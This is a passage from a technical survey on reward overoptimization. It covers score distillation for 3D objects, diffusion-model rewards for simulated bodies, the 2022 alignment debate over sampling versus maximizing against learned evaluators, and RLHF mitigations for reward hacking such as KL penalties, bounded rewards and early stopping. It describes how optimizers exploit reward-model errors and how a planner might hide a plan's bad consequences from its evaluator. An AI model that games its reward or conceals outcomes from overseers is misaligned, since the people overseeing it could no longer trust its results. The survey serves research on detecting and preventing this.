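Nothing in these tests looks like overoptimization. Gemini's grade rose with the number of reward-weighted steps and levelled off at about 600 of 1,000. Overoptimization may be absent because the diffusion model supplies every correction and the reward model only changes their weights. If the program kept only the best of ten noise samples, each choice would amount to 1.4 nats of KL divergence, as in best-of-10 sampling from a language model. That is small, but a run makes up to 1,000 such choices, so small steps alone don't guarantee that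 a run avoids overoptimization.

### Keeping the reward's gradient away from the pixels

Leng and colleagues argue that DreamReward's use of the reward gradient is unsound because reward models learn from clean images. During score distillation, the program has only a noisy render and a one-step estimate of the clean image. At high noise, that estimate is a blurred average of many possible images, unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The score may then be unreliable, and its gradient can conflict with the diffusion model's correction at individual pixels.

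Their method, preference score distillation, compares two noise samples as DreamDPO does, but keeps the ordinary SDS terms. Write $\delta_{\text{gen}}$ for the denoising term, $\delta_{\text{cls}}$ for the caption term, $\gamma$ for the guidance weight, and $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ for the diffusion model's prediction on the winner minus its prediction on the loser. With rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$, the correction to the render is

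$$\delta_{\text{gen}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{cls}} + \frac{\gamma\,\|\delta_{\text{cls}}\|}{1 + e^{\,r_w - r_l}}\;\frac{\delta_{\text{pref}}}{\|\delta_{\text{pref}}\|}$$

The winner's reward is never below the loser's, so the denominator is at least 2 and the preference term is at most half as long as the weighted caption term. The reward model still scores blurred guesses and may pick the wrong winner. But its error can only swap the two samples, and the diffusion model always supplies the direction of the correction.

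The method uses the reward's gradient in one place, to adjust the negative prompt. Image generators often take a negative prompt, which is a list of faults to steer away from. The text encoder turns this list into numbers called an embedding. Leng and colleagues start from a hand-written list and adjust its embedding to raise the reward, following the gradient back through the diffusion model. The reward can therefore alter the object only by changing what the diffusion model steers away from.

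The parts were tested separately on the 40 difficult captions. HPSv2.1 supplied the training reward, and the other three scorers were not used in training.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | ImageReward | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVDream | 0.20 | −0.63 | 19.22 | 8.39 |
| Preference term only | 0.20 | −0.60 | 19.28 | 8.51 |
| With learned embedding, normal learning rate | 0.23 | −0.25 | 19.99 | 10.12 |
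| With learned embedding, four times the learning rate | 0.24 | −0.49 | 19.85 | 9.98 |

The preference term alone changed almost nothing. Nearly all the improvement came from the embedding, the part of the method that uses the reward's gradient. On flat images the preference term did more, raising ImageReward from 0.04 to 0.22, but that score only matched ordinary sampling from the same model.

In the last row, quadrupling the learning rate raised the proxy, the training reward, from 0.23 to 0.24, but three other scores fell. ImageReward lost almost two thirds of its gain, PickScore and MPS lost much less, and all three stayed above MVDream's scores. In a single-caption example, the highest learning rate also gave the highest reward but a visibly worse image, which Leng and colleagues call reward hacking.

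This is the closest match in score distillation to the proxy and gold curves from language models, but it compares final results at two learning rates, not successive points in one run. The three held-out scorers are also reward models for images and may share faults with HPSv2.1. Human participants preferred the new method to MVDream, DreamDPO and DreamReward, but they were tested only on results from the normal setting.

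Leng and colleagues present the geometry of the objects as further evidence against pixel gradients. On a test of whether an object's surface agrees with the depth that a separate network estimates from its renders, their method scored 81.0 and DreamReward scored 70.4. However, DreamReward used Reward3D and their method used HPSv2.1, so the difference could come from the reward model. They also don't report a score for MVDream alone, so we can't tell whether adding Reward3D damaged the geometry.

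Repeated faces remained when the single-view model Stable Diffusion 2.1 replaced MVDream. HPSv2.1 also scores one picture at a time, so it can't detect a face that repeats across views. Reward3D might do better, since it gave an object a lower score after Ye and colleagues replaced one of the object's views with a picture showing an extra face. They also ran their method with Stable Diffusion as the only diffusion model, but did not count repeated faces.

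### Frozen diffusion models as rewards for simulated bodies

In Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, the diffusion model supplies the reward and a reinforcement learning algorithm does the optimizing. Their method, TADPoLe, trains a simulated body to do what a caption describes, such as "a person kneeling". After each action, the program renders a frame, adds noise to it, and runs Stable Diffusion 2.1 with and without the caption. It computes two quantities:

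$$r_{\text{align}} = \|\epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon_\phi(z_t; t)\|^2$$

$$r_{\text{rec}} = \|\epsilon_\phi(z_t; t) - \epsilon\|^2 - \|\epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon\|^2$$

The first measures how much the caption changes the prediction. The second measures how much the caption helps the model to identify the added noise. The reward is

$$r = \text{symlog}(2000\, r_{\text{align}}) + \text{symlog}(200\, r_{\text{rec}}), \qquad \text{symlog}(u) = \text{sign}(u)\,\log(1+|u|)$$

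SDS moves the image along the caption term, while this reward includes only the term's squared length. A large value could therefore mean that the caption pulls the frame strongly in any direction, even away from what it shows. The reward separates good frames from bad ones only at moderate noise levels, and at low noise it may even fall as the frame fits the caption better.

Luo and colleagues intend $r_{\text{rec}}$ to measure how natural the frame looks, but an oddity that increases both errors equally leaves it unchanged. In the earlier example of the fox's redness, $r_{\text{align}}$ is the same for every picture, while the average $r_{\text{rec}}$ rises with redness without limit. When picture and noise contribute equally to the variance, the average $r_{\text{rec}}$ is about 200 times as large at a redness of 10 as at the typical redness of 0.1. The logarithm weakens this incentive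 but doesn't remove it. In the experiments, the simulator probably provides much of the missing restraint, because it can render only a given body that obeys its physics.

The table compares rewards from three sources, using each task's official reward function as the final score. For walking, both learned rewards come from models that evaluate several frames together.

| Task | CLIP-type reward | Diffusion reward | Official reward |
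|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | 247 | 254 | 288 |
| Humanoid walking | 26 | 146 | 275 |
| Dog walking | 15 | 60 | 280 |

The diffusion reward worked well for a fixed pose and less well for movement. It was also used to train poses that have no official reward function. Between 60% and 84% of the 25 participants agreed that the bodies matched captions such as "a person doing splits" or "a dog standing". During the walking runs, the diffusion reward and the official reward were positively correlated, and Luo and colleagues report no later decline.

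The method did worse on robot-arm tasks where the program already had an accurate signal of success. With that signal alone, the arm succeeded 50.6% of the time on average over 12 tasks. Adding the diffusion reward lowered the average to 42.2%, and adding the CLIP reward lowered it to 20.8%. The diffusion reward reduced success at closing a window from 93% to 30%, but it made one task possible, raising success at opening a door from 0% to 40%. Adding a learned critic can therefore help an optimizer with tasks it would otherwise fail, but it can also lower success on tasks the optimizer could already do.

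Luo and colleagues warn that the agent may stand still, because a frame of a motionless dog already matches the word "dog" in "a dog walking". Results also vary between runs, because the program draws new noise for every frame.

The scale of the reward also matters a lot. Without the symlog function, the average score for humanoid walking fell from 226 to 5 in a test with three seeds. Some of the advantage over CLIP may therefore come from better scaling, especially since Luo and colleagues chose the weights of 2,000 and 200 using official scores for standing and walking.

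A score-matching motion prior does a similar job for movement, using a diffusion model trained on recorded human motion instead of images. The frozen model rewards motions whose added noise it can predict well, and a separate reward covers the task. Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* that such a model measures whether a motion is plausible in general, not whether it suits the current situation. A humanoid may need to walk to a nearby target, run to a distant one, or turn round first. A prior that doesn't account for the target can favor whichever motion is most common in the recordings, just as a single-view critic that doesn't account for the camera favors the front of a dog.

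Mo and colleagues freeze the diffusion model and add a small trained network that accounts for the task's current state. It gives more weight to recorded motions that resemble the policy's own successful ones. This improved the final score and sped up learning on all five tasks, from steering to dodging a ball.

The results can be much worse when the task reward is sparse. *EXPERTGEN* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested a baseline called SMP, apparently a score-matching motion prior, on eight robot-arm tasks that reward only complete success. SMP opened a drawer 99.9% of the time but scored 0.0% on five other tasks and about 2% or less on the remaining two. The arm may have learned plausible movements that never reached the goal, but we can't tell from the success rates whether the prior was misleading or the search failed.

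### Training image generators on reward models

In 2023, researchers began to use reward models to change the weights of image generators themselves. They followed two main routes. DDPO and a related method, DPOK, treat each denoising step as an action and use a policy gradient. If $x_T, \dots, x_0$ are the successive pictures from noise to finished image and $\phi$ now stands for the weights in training, the update is

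$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y)\Big]$$

Some methods need only the value of the reward. ImageReward and the later method DRaFT instead differentiate the reward through the denoising steps, which gives $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\phi\, r(x_0, y)]$ and requires a differentiable reward model.

For a smooth reward and a sampler that adds fresh noise, the two formulas have the same average, so both methods optimize the same objective and the policy gradient takes noisier steps. Access to the reward's gradient should therefore affect how quickly the generator reaches a bad optimum more than which optimum it approaches. In practice the methods differ further, because programs that differentiate the reward often backpropagate through only the last sampling steps. Ye and colleagues mention the last 10 of about 40 as typical for images, and these mainly affect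 fine detail.

Leng and colleagues call overoptimization the major drawback of this kind of training and say it can harm both quality and diversity. Its visible effects depend on the reward model. *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, for example, reports strengthened colours with one reward model and muted colours with another. Overoptimization can also occur without a gradient from the critic, as it did in Gao and colleagues' language models, which received only a number for each answer.

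Several methods from 2025 train on pairs of images instead of maximizing a score. Diffusion-NPO, for example, trains a model on what people dislike and steers the generator away from it. ReNeg uses a reward model to learn only a negative embedding, and this approach inspired the embedding in preference score distillation.

Leng and colleagues also tried their learned embeddings in ordinary image generation. On the same 40 captions with five seeds each, the ImageReward score rose from −0.31 to −0.11 for MVDream and from 0.30 to 0.41 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The embeddings came from optimizing 3D objects with MVDream, so the gain with Stable Diffusion shows that they didn't work only because of quirks in MVDream.

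Another approach leaves the generator unchanged and searches for good starting noise, as *ITS3D* did for 3D objects. Xu and colleagues do the same for a robot whose actions are generated by a diffusion model, and they also keep the noise close to its usual distribution. Their robot put an object into a closed drawer 80.7% of the time, versus 1.0% for DPPO, which changes the diffusion model's weights by policy gradient. Both methods used the simulator's true record of success, so the gap comes from the search rather than from an error in a learned reward.

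### Access to the gradient and the kind of critic

One set of results from Leng and colleagues nearly separates the two factors. They tested two reward models and three ways of using them, on 200 captions with MVDream. PickScore and MPS are held-out reward models, and the last column comes from Qwen2.5-VL, an AI model that answers questions about whether the object matches its caption.

| Reward model | How the program uses it | PickScore | MPS | Match to caption |
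|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Ranking only (DreamDPO) | 20.48 | 9.00 | 75.7 |
| HPSv2.1 | Ranking plus learned embedding | 20.99 | 10.26 | 75.7 |
| Reward3D | Gradient into the pixels (DreamReward) | 21.40 | 10.19 | 74.4 |
| Reward3D | Ranking plus learned embedding | 21.49 | 10.40 | 90.6 |

Replacing HPSv2.1 with Reward3D while keeping the learned embedding raised PickScore by 0.50 and caption match by 15 points. Replacing the pixel gradient with the learned embedding while keeping Reward3D raised PickScore by only 0.09 but caption match by 16 points. Neither factor is consistently more important. The table also lacks a run that sends HPSv2.1's gradient straight into the pixels, which would help show whether DreamReward's faults come from Reward3D or from how the program uses it.

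The evidence as a whole suggests that access to the gradient determines how far the reward rises, while the kind of critic determines what goes wrong. In preference score distillation, ranking alone left the training reward at 0.20, while using the gradient raised it to 0.23 or 0.24, far enough to make other scores worse. Among the different critics, the aesthetic reward weakened the fit to the caption, a single-view reward did not remove the repeated faces, and the CLIP reward did more harm than the diffusion reward on the robot-arm tasks even though both returned only a number.

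It is still unclear how fast each method degrades, because none of these experiments tracks human ratings through a long run. A better test would optimize the same starting object against one reward model twice, once with its gradient and once with only its scores, and compare human ratings at equal reward. Repeating the test with a diffusion model as the critic would show the effect of the critic. The gradient and score-only results may look much more alike at equal reward, as with Gao and colleagues' two ways of optimizing, unless the gradient leads the optimizer to pixel patterns that sampling would almost never find. A simple first step would be to extend DreamReward's final stage, which runs on the reward alone, well beyond 200 steps and have people rate the object at intervals.

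## The argument among alignment researchers over sampling and maximizing

In autumn 2022, within weeks of DreamFusion's release, alignment researchers were arguing about whether image generators gave a reason to worry less about advanced AI. They argued from an analogy with pictures of faces. The central issue was the difference between drawing samples from a learned model and searching for whatever the model rates highest.

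### Faces as a reason for optimism

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI would endanger humanity. Part of that argument is that human values are fragile, so an AI that learned nearly all of them could still bring about a terrible future. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, gives the example of a powerful agent that values conscious experience but has no equivalent of boredom. It might fill the universe with copies of the single experience it rated best.

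Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense. A picture of a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet networks trained on photographs include the nose even though nobody wrote a rule for it. Perhaps a network could learn human values just as completely.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about AI risk, replied on Twitter that he would be impressed once the supposedly most face-like image of all looked human. People then disagreed about which image that was.

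One commenter took it to be the output of a face generator whose input noise is set to its most probable value, zero. With that input, StyleGAN2-ADA, a widely used generator, produced an ordinary face. Others took it to be the picture that gets the highest possible score from a network trained to recognize faces. Nobody in the exchange produced that picture, but both sides expected it to look strange.

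The StyleGAN test is weaker than it looks. The most probable noise doesn't necessarily produce the most probable picture, because a generator maps some regions of noise to many pictures and others to only a few. The test also covers only pictures that the generator can make, and this one had learned to make faces.

### Why an evaluator has a harder job

The critics' best argument was that a model of human values would be used differently from a face generator. A face generator only has to turn random noise into typical faces, while a model of human values has to rank possible outcomes so that a planner can pick the best. The planner will search out any outcome that the model overrates, so accuracy on typical cases is weak evidence of accuracy on the cases that the search finds.

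*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a search could find errors that random sampling almost never found. They trained a network to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million random points. But its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on each sphere.

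In a recorded conversation about Grace's essay, one participant made the same point using generative adversarial networks. In these networks, the generator and discriminator normally train together. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the generator eventually finds a defect in the discriminator and produces pictures that fool it without looking real.

### The reply that diffusion models sample

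The main defender of Grace's analogy, another commenter, answered that this describes an outdated method. DeepDream, a 2015 program from Google, altered pictures to excite a recognition network and filled them with eyes and dog faces. Diffusion models instead draw samples. In the notation used for guidance, with $x$ for the picture and $y$ for the caption, they aim at

$$p(x \mid y) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

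The first factor keeps the picture realistic and the second makes it fit the caption. A larger model or more computation brings the samples closer to this distribution without pushing them towards an extreme. A planner could work the same way, with $x$ as a course of action and $y$ as a good outcome. It would sample plausible plans that lead to good outcomes instead of searching for the plan with the highest score.

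On this view, an evaluator with too much influence could produce the planner's equivalent of a grotesque face, an unrealistic plan that would fail harmlessly. The dangerous failure would come from an evaluator too weak to tell good plans from bad ones, like getting a realistic picture of a corpse after asking for a happy child. The defender conceded that a very high guidance weight gives bizarre pictures, but regarded that as a bad setting that people would avoid. The defender also expected people to keep retraining the evaluator as the planner improved, and so considered the frozen discriminator a straw man.

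*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, supports part of this. It rates several approaches to alignment by how well the main system could exploit a learned helper, such as a reward model, and how much incentive it would have to do so. The ratings are FAR AI's own judgments. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and imitation of human behaviour are both rated medium for ability, but the incentive is high for reinforcement learning and low for imitation. The overall risk is therefore rated high for reinforcement learning and low to medium for imitation. An imitator only has to match the demonstrations, and the closest it comes to reward hacking is overfitting to them.

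### The cost of staying typical

According to the same essay, imitation reaches only about human performance. Critics of the face analogy made a related objection to the diffusion planner. Guidance trades quality against typicality, which matters little for faces because photographs of faces are common. But many good futures, and the plans that lead to them, would look unusual from the present. One critic predicted that it would be very hard to get a good face from a guided diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces.

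A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a good plan is a trillion times rarer than an ordinary one, and the evaluator gives it a 0.9 chance of a good outcome against 0.3 for the ordinary plan. Plain sampling will practically never return the good plan. To make the two equally likely, the planner has to raise the evaluator's probability to the power $w$ that satisfies

$$(0.9/0.3)^{w} = 10^{12}, \qquad w \approx 25$$

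If a harmful plan is just as rare but the evaluator mistakenly rates it at 0.95, then at a power of 25 it is about four times as likely as the good plan. Giving the evaluator enough influence to make a rare plan reachable also magnifies its small errors.

The defender replied that a planner could learn from simulated futures instead of human behaviour, so its range of typical plans could extend beyond what people have tried. That would make good plans less rare and reduce the power needed to find them. But learning this way also produces plans unlike those the evaluator was trained on, and the defender agreed that the evaluator would then need retraining.

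Critics also made an argument that doesn't depend on learned evaluators. Even flawless human labellers would judge a plan by what they could see of it, and it may be easier to make an outcome look good than to make it good. The defender thought testing the AI inside a sealed simulation would deal with such deception.

### Could training make evaluators robust?

The two sides also disagreed about how permanent evaluators' weaknesses are. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradient descent would always contain strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano guessed that with enough data and a large enough network, adversarial training would probably remove them. Adversarial training repeatedly finds small changes to inputs that fool the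 network and teaches it the right answers.

Later evidence favors Christiano somewhat. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained image classifiers in this way, then altered photographs to change the classifiers' answers. The alterations measured up to 30 on a scale where two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered pictures for less than a second also changed their answers, while random alterations of the same size had no effect. Optimizing against these classifiers produced pictures that looked to people like the new category, which is close to what Soares had asked for. However, the search started from real photographs and could move only a limited distance from them.

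The experiment also shows that small, well-chosen changes can mislead people, so an evaluator that matched human perception perfectly would have the same weakness. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that adversarial training assumes a picture very close to a labelled photograph deserves the same label. A planner that can change anything in the world isn't limited to outcomes close to labelled ones, so someone would have to supply correct labels for outcomes that nobody has seen.

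### Score distillation as a test case

Neither side seems to have discussed DreamFusion, so what follows is an inference from the 3D results. Score distillation is relevant because it applies an optimizer to the kind of network that the defender said people only sample from. Poole and colleagues call their method "sampling via optimization", which blurs the distinction between sampling and maximizing, but each run climbs towards a peak.

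The three ways of using a learned model give visibly different results.

| Use of the model | What the program does | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Draws from $p(x \mid y)$ | Convincing pictures |
| Score distillation | Climbs $\log p(x) + (1+\omega)\log p(y \mid x)$, with added noise | Recognizable objects with repeated faces, garish colours and smooth surfaces |
| Maximizing a recognition score | Climbs a classifier's or CLIP's score | DeepDream's eyes and dog faces; Dream Fields' objects with unrecognizable shapes |

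Score distillation results clearly support the critics' central premise, that a model can be good to sample from and worse to optimize against. On flat images, ordinary sampling had an FID of 49 and SDS had 86. Both used the same frozen model and captions, so the difference can't come from what the model failed to learn.

Maximizing doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the SDS update rule has its own faults. *Mean Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking* (2026) replaces it with an update that stops at the actual peaks of the model's distribution, which SDS can miss. This gave better 2D images and better 3D objects with Stable Diffusion. If reaching a peak were the whole problem, a method that reaches peaks more accurately should have done worse. The peaks reached from a random start may also be much less bland than the highest peaks, where Karczewski and colleagues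 found blank and cartoon-like images.

The results count against the stronger expectation that optimizing against a learned model produces something alien. Reviewers judged that most objects from a reconstruction of DreamFusion matched their captions, even though most also had repeated parts or similar faults. A dog with three faces is still clearly a dog, and its fault is systematic, unlike the scattered pixel changes that fool an ordinary classifier.

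The failure of score distillation sampling (SDS) to find adversarial examples is weak evidence that diffusion models are robust, because several restraints on the optimizer help to explain it. The optimizer works through a renderer that favors smooth shapes and limits colours, and it gets the critic's feedback only on images with added noise. It also never uses the derivative that an attacker would follow to construct an adversarial example. The hidden errors Yudkowsky describes could all be present in the diffusion model without SDS ever finding them.

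The comparison with Dream Fields supports the defender's case. Its critic, CLIP, has no model of which pictures are realistic, and Poole and colleagues say that objects optimized against it tend to lack realism and accuracy. With a diffusion model as the critic, the plain white shapes matched their captions far more often. A critic that has learned what real pictures look like seems to hold up better under optimization than one that has learned only to recognize things. DreamFusion changed other parts of the system too, so the critic may not explain all of the improvement.

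Score distillation undermines the defender's claim that nobody would choose to optimize against a frozen evaluator. *Adversarial Score Distillation* describes SDS as using a fixed discriminator, and researchers have published hundreds of objects made by optimizing against it. They had good reason to, since they wanted 3D objects and an image model can't sample one. Because lower guidance weights gave blurred results, they also chose a weight of 100, the kind of setting the defender expected people to avoid. People may likewise optimize against an evaluator of plans when they want something that no available model can sample. Once enough 3D data existed, much of the field returned to sampling, as the defender would have predicted, but that solution requires examples of the thing one wants.

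Retraining the discriminator, the defender's other safeguard, helped only in part, since VSD's continually updated second model improved surfaces but left the repeated faces.

The results support Grace's premise fairly well. Image models had learned what a dog's face looks like, and optimizing against a critic that judged four views together produced no repeated faces in 100 objects. A network could therefore learn the missing requirement once researchers gave it suitable data and showed it the relevant views. With the earlier single-view critics, however, a single omission spoiled most of the objects. Those critics checked almost everything about a dog except whether its sides belonged to the same animal, and the optimizer produced dogs that were wrong in that respect. The old argument about leaving one thing out still applies to how people connect a critic to a task, even if the critic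 has learned its subject well.

### From objects to conduct

A diffusion model estimates which pictures are common, while an evaluator of conduct has to estimate which actions are good. This difference matters little for dogs, since most photographs of dogs show acceptable dogs. It can matter more for conduct, because common behaviour is often bad and the best action in a new situation may have no precedent. Score distillation hints at what happens when examples are scarce. Stable Diffusion produced the requested back view of an animal only 14.6% of the time, and the extra face in SDS results often appears on the back. This fits the critics' prediction about rare targets, although SDS also contributes to the fault by scoring views separately.

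Anyone can find a second face on a generated 3D object by turning it around, but a plan's worst consequence may appear only after someone has carried out the plan. A planner that models its evaluator might also hide that consequence on purpose. The 3D results therefore can't show how often a bad plan would escape notice. They are more informative about errors that arise without any intent to deceive.

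Score distillation artifacts are evidence only about systems in which something searches for a high score. Some alignment researchers argue that a capable agent needn't do this. A person who cares about a friend doesn't look for the plan that would most strongly trigger the feeling of having helped, and would avoid a drug that produced the feeling by itself. An agent like this could have imperfect values without constantly searching for plans that exploit their flaws. Other researchers reply that developers still have to instil those values, and that if they do it by rewarding whatever an evaluator approves of, training can exploit the evaluator's errors before the agent has any values to protect. Score distillation resembles that training process, with a frozen critic and an optimizer outside the thing being shaped. It doesn't include an agent that could notice a flaw in its own evaluator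 and choose not to exploit it.

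## Which fixes carry over to reinforcement learning, one by one

Nearly every fix for score distillation has a counterpart that someone has tried in reinforcement learning, often with the proxy and gold scores that score distillation lacks. A fix carries over if its counterpart acts on the same cause. In a few pairs, the two methods have little in common beyond how they are described, so only evidence from reinforcement learning can support the counterpart.

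### Lower guidance, KL penalties and early stopping

Lowering the guidance weight corresponds to raising the weight of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. In score distillation, a lower guidance weight works only with a repaired denoising term, because plain SDS produces blurry results at ordinary guidance weights. A language model starts out fluent, so a strong KL penalty limits how much its answers improve but doesn't spoil them.

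Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a much smaller reward model, after deliberately flipping a quarter of the preference labels used to train the reward model. They needed a KL weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization with the penalty alone, and this lowered the final gold score considerably. In a similar simulation, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, found that raising the weight helped up to 0.001 and hurt beyond that. The two weights aren't comparable because they depend on the scale of the rewards.

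*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can also fail completely when the proxy reward is the true value plus a heavy-tailed error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$.

Suppose the starting model's answers have an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy could copy the starting model except in one respect, raising the chance of an error above 10,000 from one in a hundred million to one in a thousand. Its average proxy reward rises by about 10, and the KL cost is roughly

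$$0.001 \times \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} \approx 0.01 \text{ nats}$$

If the policy instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, the gain is still about 10, but the KL divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. A larger penalty weight can't prevent this, because rarer and more extreme errors can always produce the same gain with less divergence. Almost all the policy's answers are the same as before, so their true value hardly changes. With a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, by contrast, raising the average error by 10 requires a divergence of at least 50 nats.

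Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, since a reward model that favors long answers makes errors that depend on the answer's length.

To see which case applies in practice, they used open reward models to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 answers written by a Llama model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that gave the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 in reward, too little to make the exploit worthwhile.

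Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately created the dangerous case, heavy-tailed proxy rewards, by raising the size of each reward to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. At a power of 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of answers stays the same. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 1,500 steps with a KL penalty. With these rewards, the gold score rose and then collapsed while the proxy score generally kept rising.

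Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence prevented the collapse. For an order $\alpha$ above 1, this divergence is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

A Rényi penalty of order above 1 penalizes making a very rare answer common much more heavily than a KL penalty does. In the example above, the order-2 divergence is about 4.6 nats whether the policy targets errors above 10,000 or above a million. However, Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty weight throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the stability may come from the penalty being stricter rather than from its shape.

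A stricter penalty shape can give worse results. *SpatialThinker* (2025) compared a KL penalty, a chi-squared penalty (closely related to the order-2 Rényi divergence) and no penalty for a model that reasons about space in images. The KL penalty gave the best results, and the chi-squared penalty did worse than no penalty on several subtasks.

Another remedy is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a reward that grows quickly at first and then levels off. It applies a sigmoid to the difference between an answer's reward and a reference answer's reward. A difference of 2 becomes 0.88 and a difference of 10,000 becomes 1, so an outlier that occurs once in a thousand answers can add at most 0.001 to the average. A NeRF's bounded colours may help similarly at high guidance weights.

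*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to reasoning runs that succeeded without a KL penalty, including one where fixed rules computed the reward. The paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can follow a bad proxy without improving the proxy. Lower guidance likewise reduces the damage from excessive optimization but leaves the proxy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty's protection depends on light-tailed errors or a bounded reward.

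Early stopping works only if the score falls when the fault appears. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a training job after its evaluation score drops several times in a row, and keeps the best saved version. When 80% of the jobs were reinforcement learning from human feedback, it caught 99% of the reward-hacking jobs, and 98% of its alarms were correct. A detector that triggered when the training loss leveled off caught only 38%. Neither rule would help with a fault like the Janus problem, which many automatic scores miss.

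Developers can also try to choose a training plan that delays reward hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained a simulator on a few small reinforcement learning runs for coding and used it to predict when detectable reward hacking would become dominant. The initial rate of hacking wasn't enough to predict this. The paper also used the simulator to compare different orders of the same training scenarios, and found curricula that ran 96.6% longer without hacking.

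### Noise in the critic's input

In score distillation, inferring noise that matches the picture reduced blur and may have kept the diffusion model on inputs similar to its training data. Slight Gaussian noise can be added to an image's pixels but not to the words of a sentence, so researchers perturb the wording or the reward model's internal values instead.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) draws on randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, the method provably returns the same answer for every input within a certain distance of the original. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs further away, and training can move a policy far from the answers it started with.

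Averaging scores over paraphrases of an instruction applies the same idea. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested reward models that use visual input to score whether a robot followed an instruction. Rewording the instruction could change the score for the same movement. Averaging over five rewordings helped, but contradictions remained and each judgment needed several queries. Training the reward model to give consistent scores worked better and added no queries during use.

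*reWordBench* (2025) applies the same training to answers. If $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of the answer $y$ and $s$ is the correct score, the training loss is

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The resulting models also became more robust to changes other than paraphrasing. But a paraphrase of a long answer is usually long too, so a reward model that overrates length can give both versions the same inflated score, and neither averaging nor consistency training will correct the bias.

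InfoRM puts the noise inside the reward model. The network turns an answer into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, draws a noisy representation $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$, and computes the reward from that. The training objective rewards correct preference predictions and penalizes the representation for how much it reveals about the answer, so features that don't help predict preferences should disappear in the noise. This design is called an information bottleneck.

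Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. On helpfulness questions, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM-trained model's answers in 49.0% of comparisons and those of a model trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty in 19.5%. The rest were ties. In the simulation with a separate gold model, the gold score kept rising throughout training. This is fairly good evidence for InfoRM, but a bottleneck removes only features that don't predict the labels, so length can survive if raters slightly prefer long answers.

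*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found across four language models and 15 datasets that overoptimized answers appear as outliers in the same representation, far from the starting model's answers. Its method penalizes that distance instead of applying a KL penalty to each word, so the policy can change its wording freely as long as its answers stay close to the starting model's in the representation. The share of outliers can also be used to decide when to stop training early.

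The method in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sounds similar, but it perturbs the weights of the model being trained instead of blurring a critic's input. This steers the model towards regions where small changes in the weights barely affect the objective. The method also works with rewards that a program verifies, where there is no learned critic.

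Adding noise carries over in part, mostly as a way to train the critic. It helps when the noise disturbs the feature that the optimizer would otherwise exploit. Inferring the noise from the current image has no clear equivalent, because reward models aren't trained to remove noise.

### Evaluators that see the whole attempt

Multi-view critics removed repeated faces by scoring four views of an object together. A reward model for a chat assistant already scores the whole answer, so this fix helps little there. It matters for agents that carry out long tasks, where a rater may see only the final result or a summary.

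A small example shows why a partial view can mislead even a well-calibrated rater. Suppose an agent installs software, and the rater sees only a log. 70% of attempts succeed and leave a clean log, 20% fail with a visible error, and 10% fail without one. The rater correctly gives a clean log a reward of

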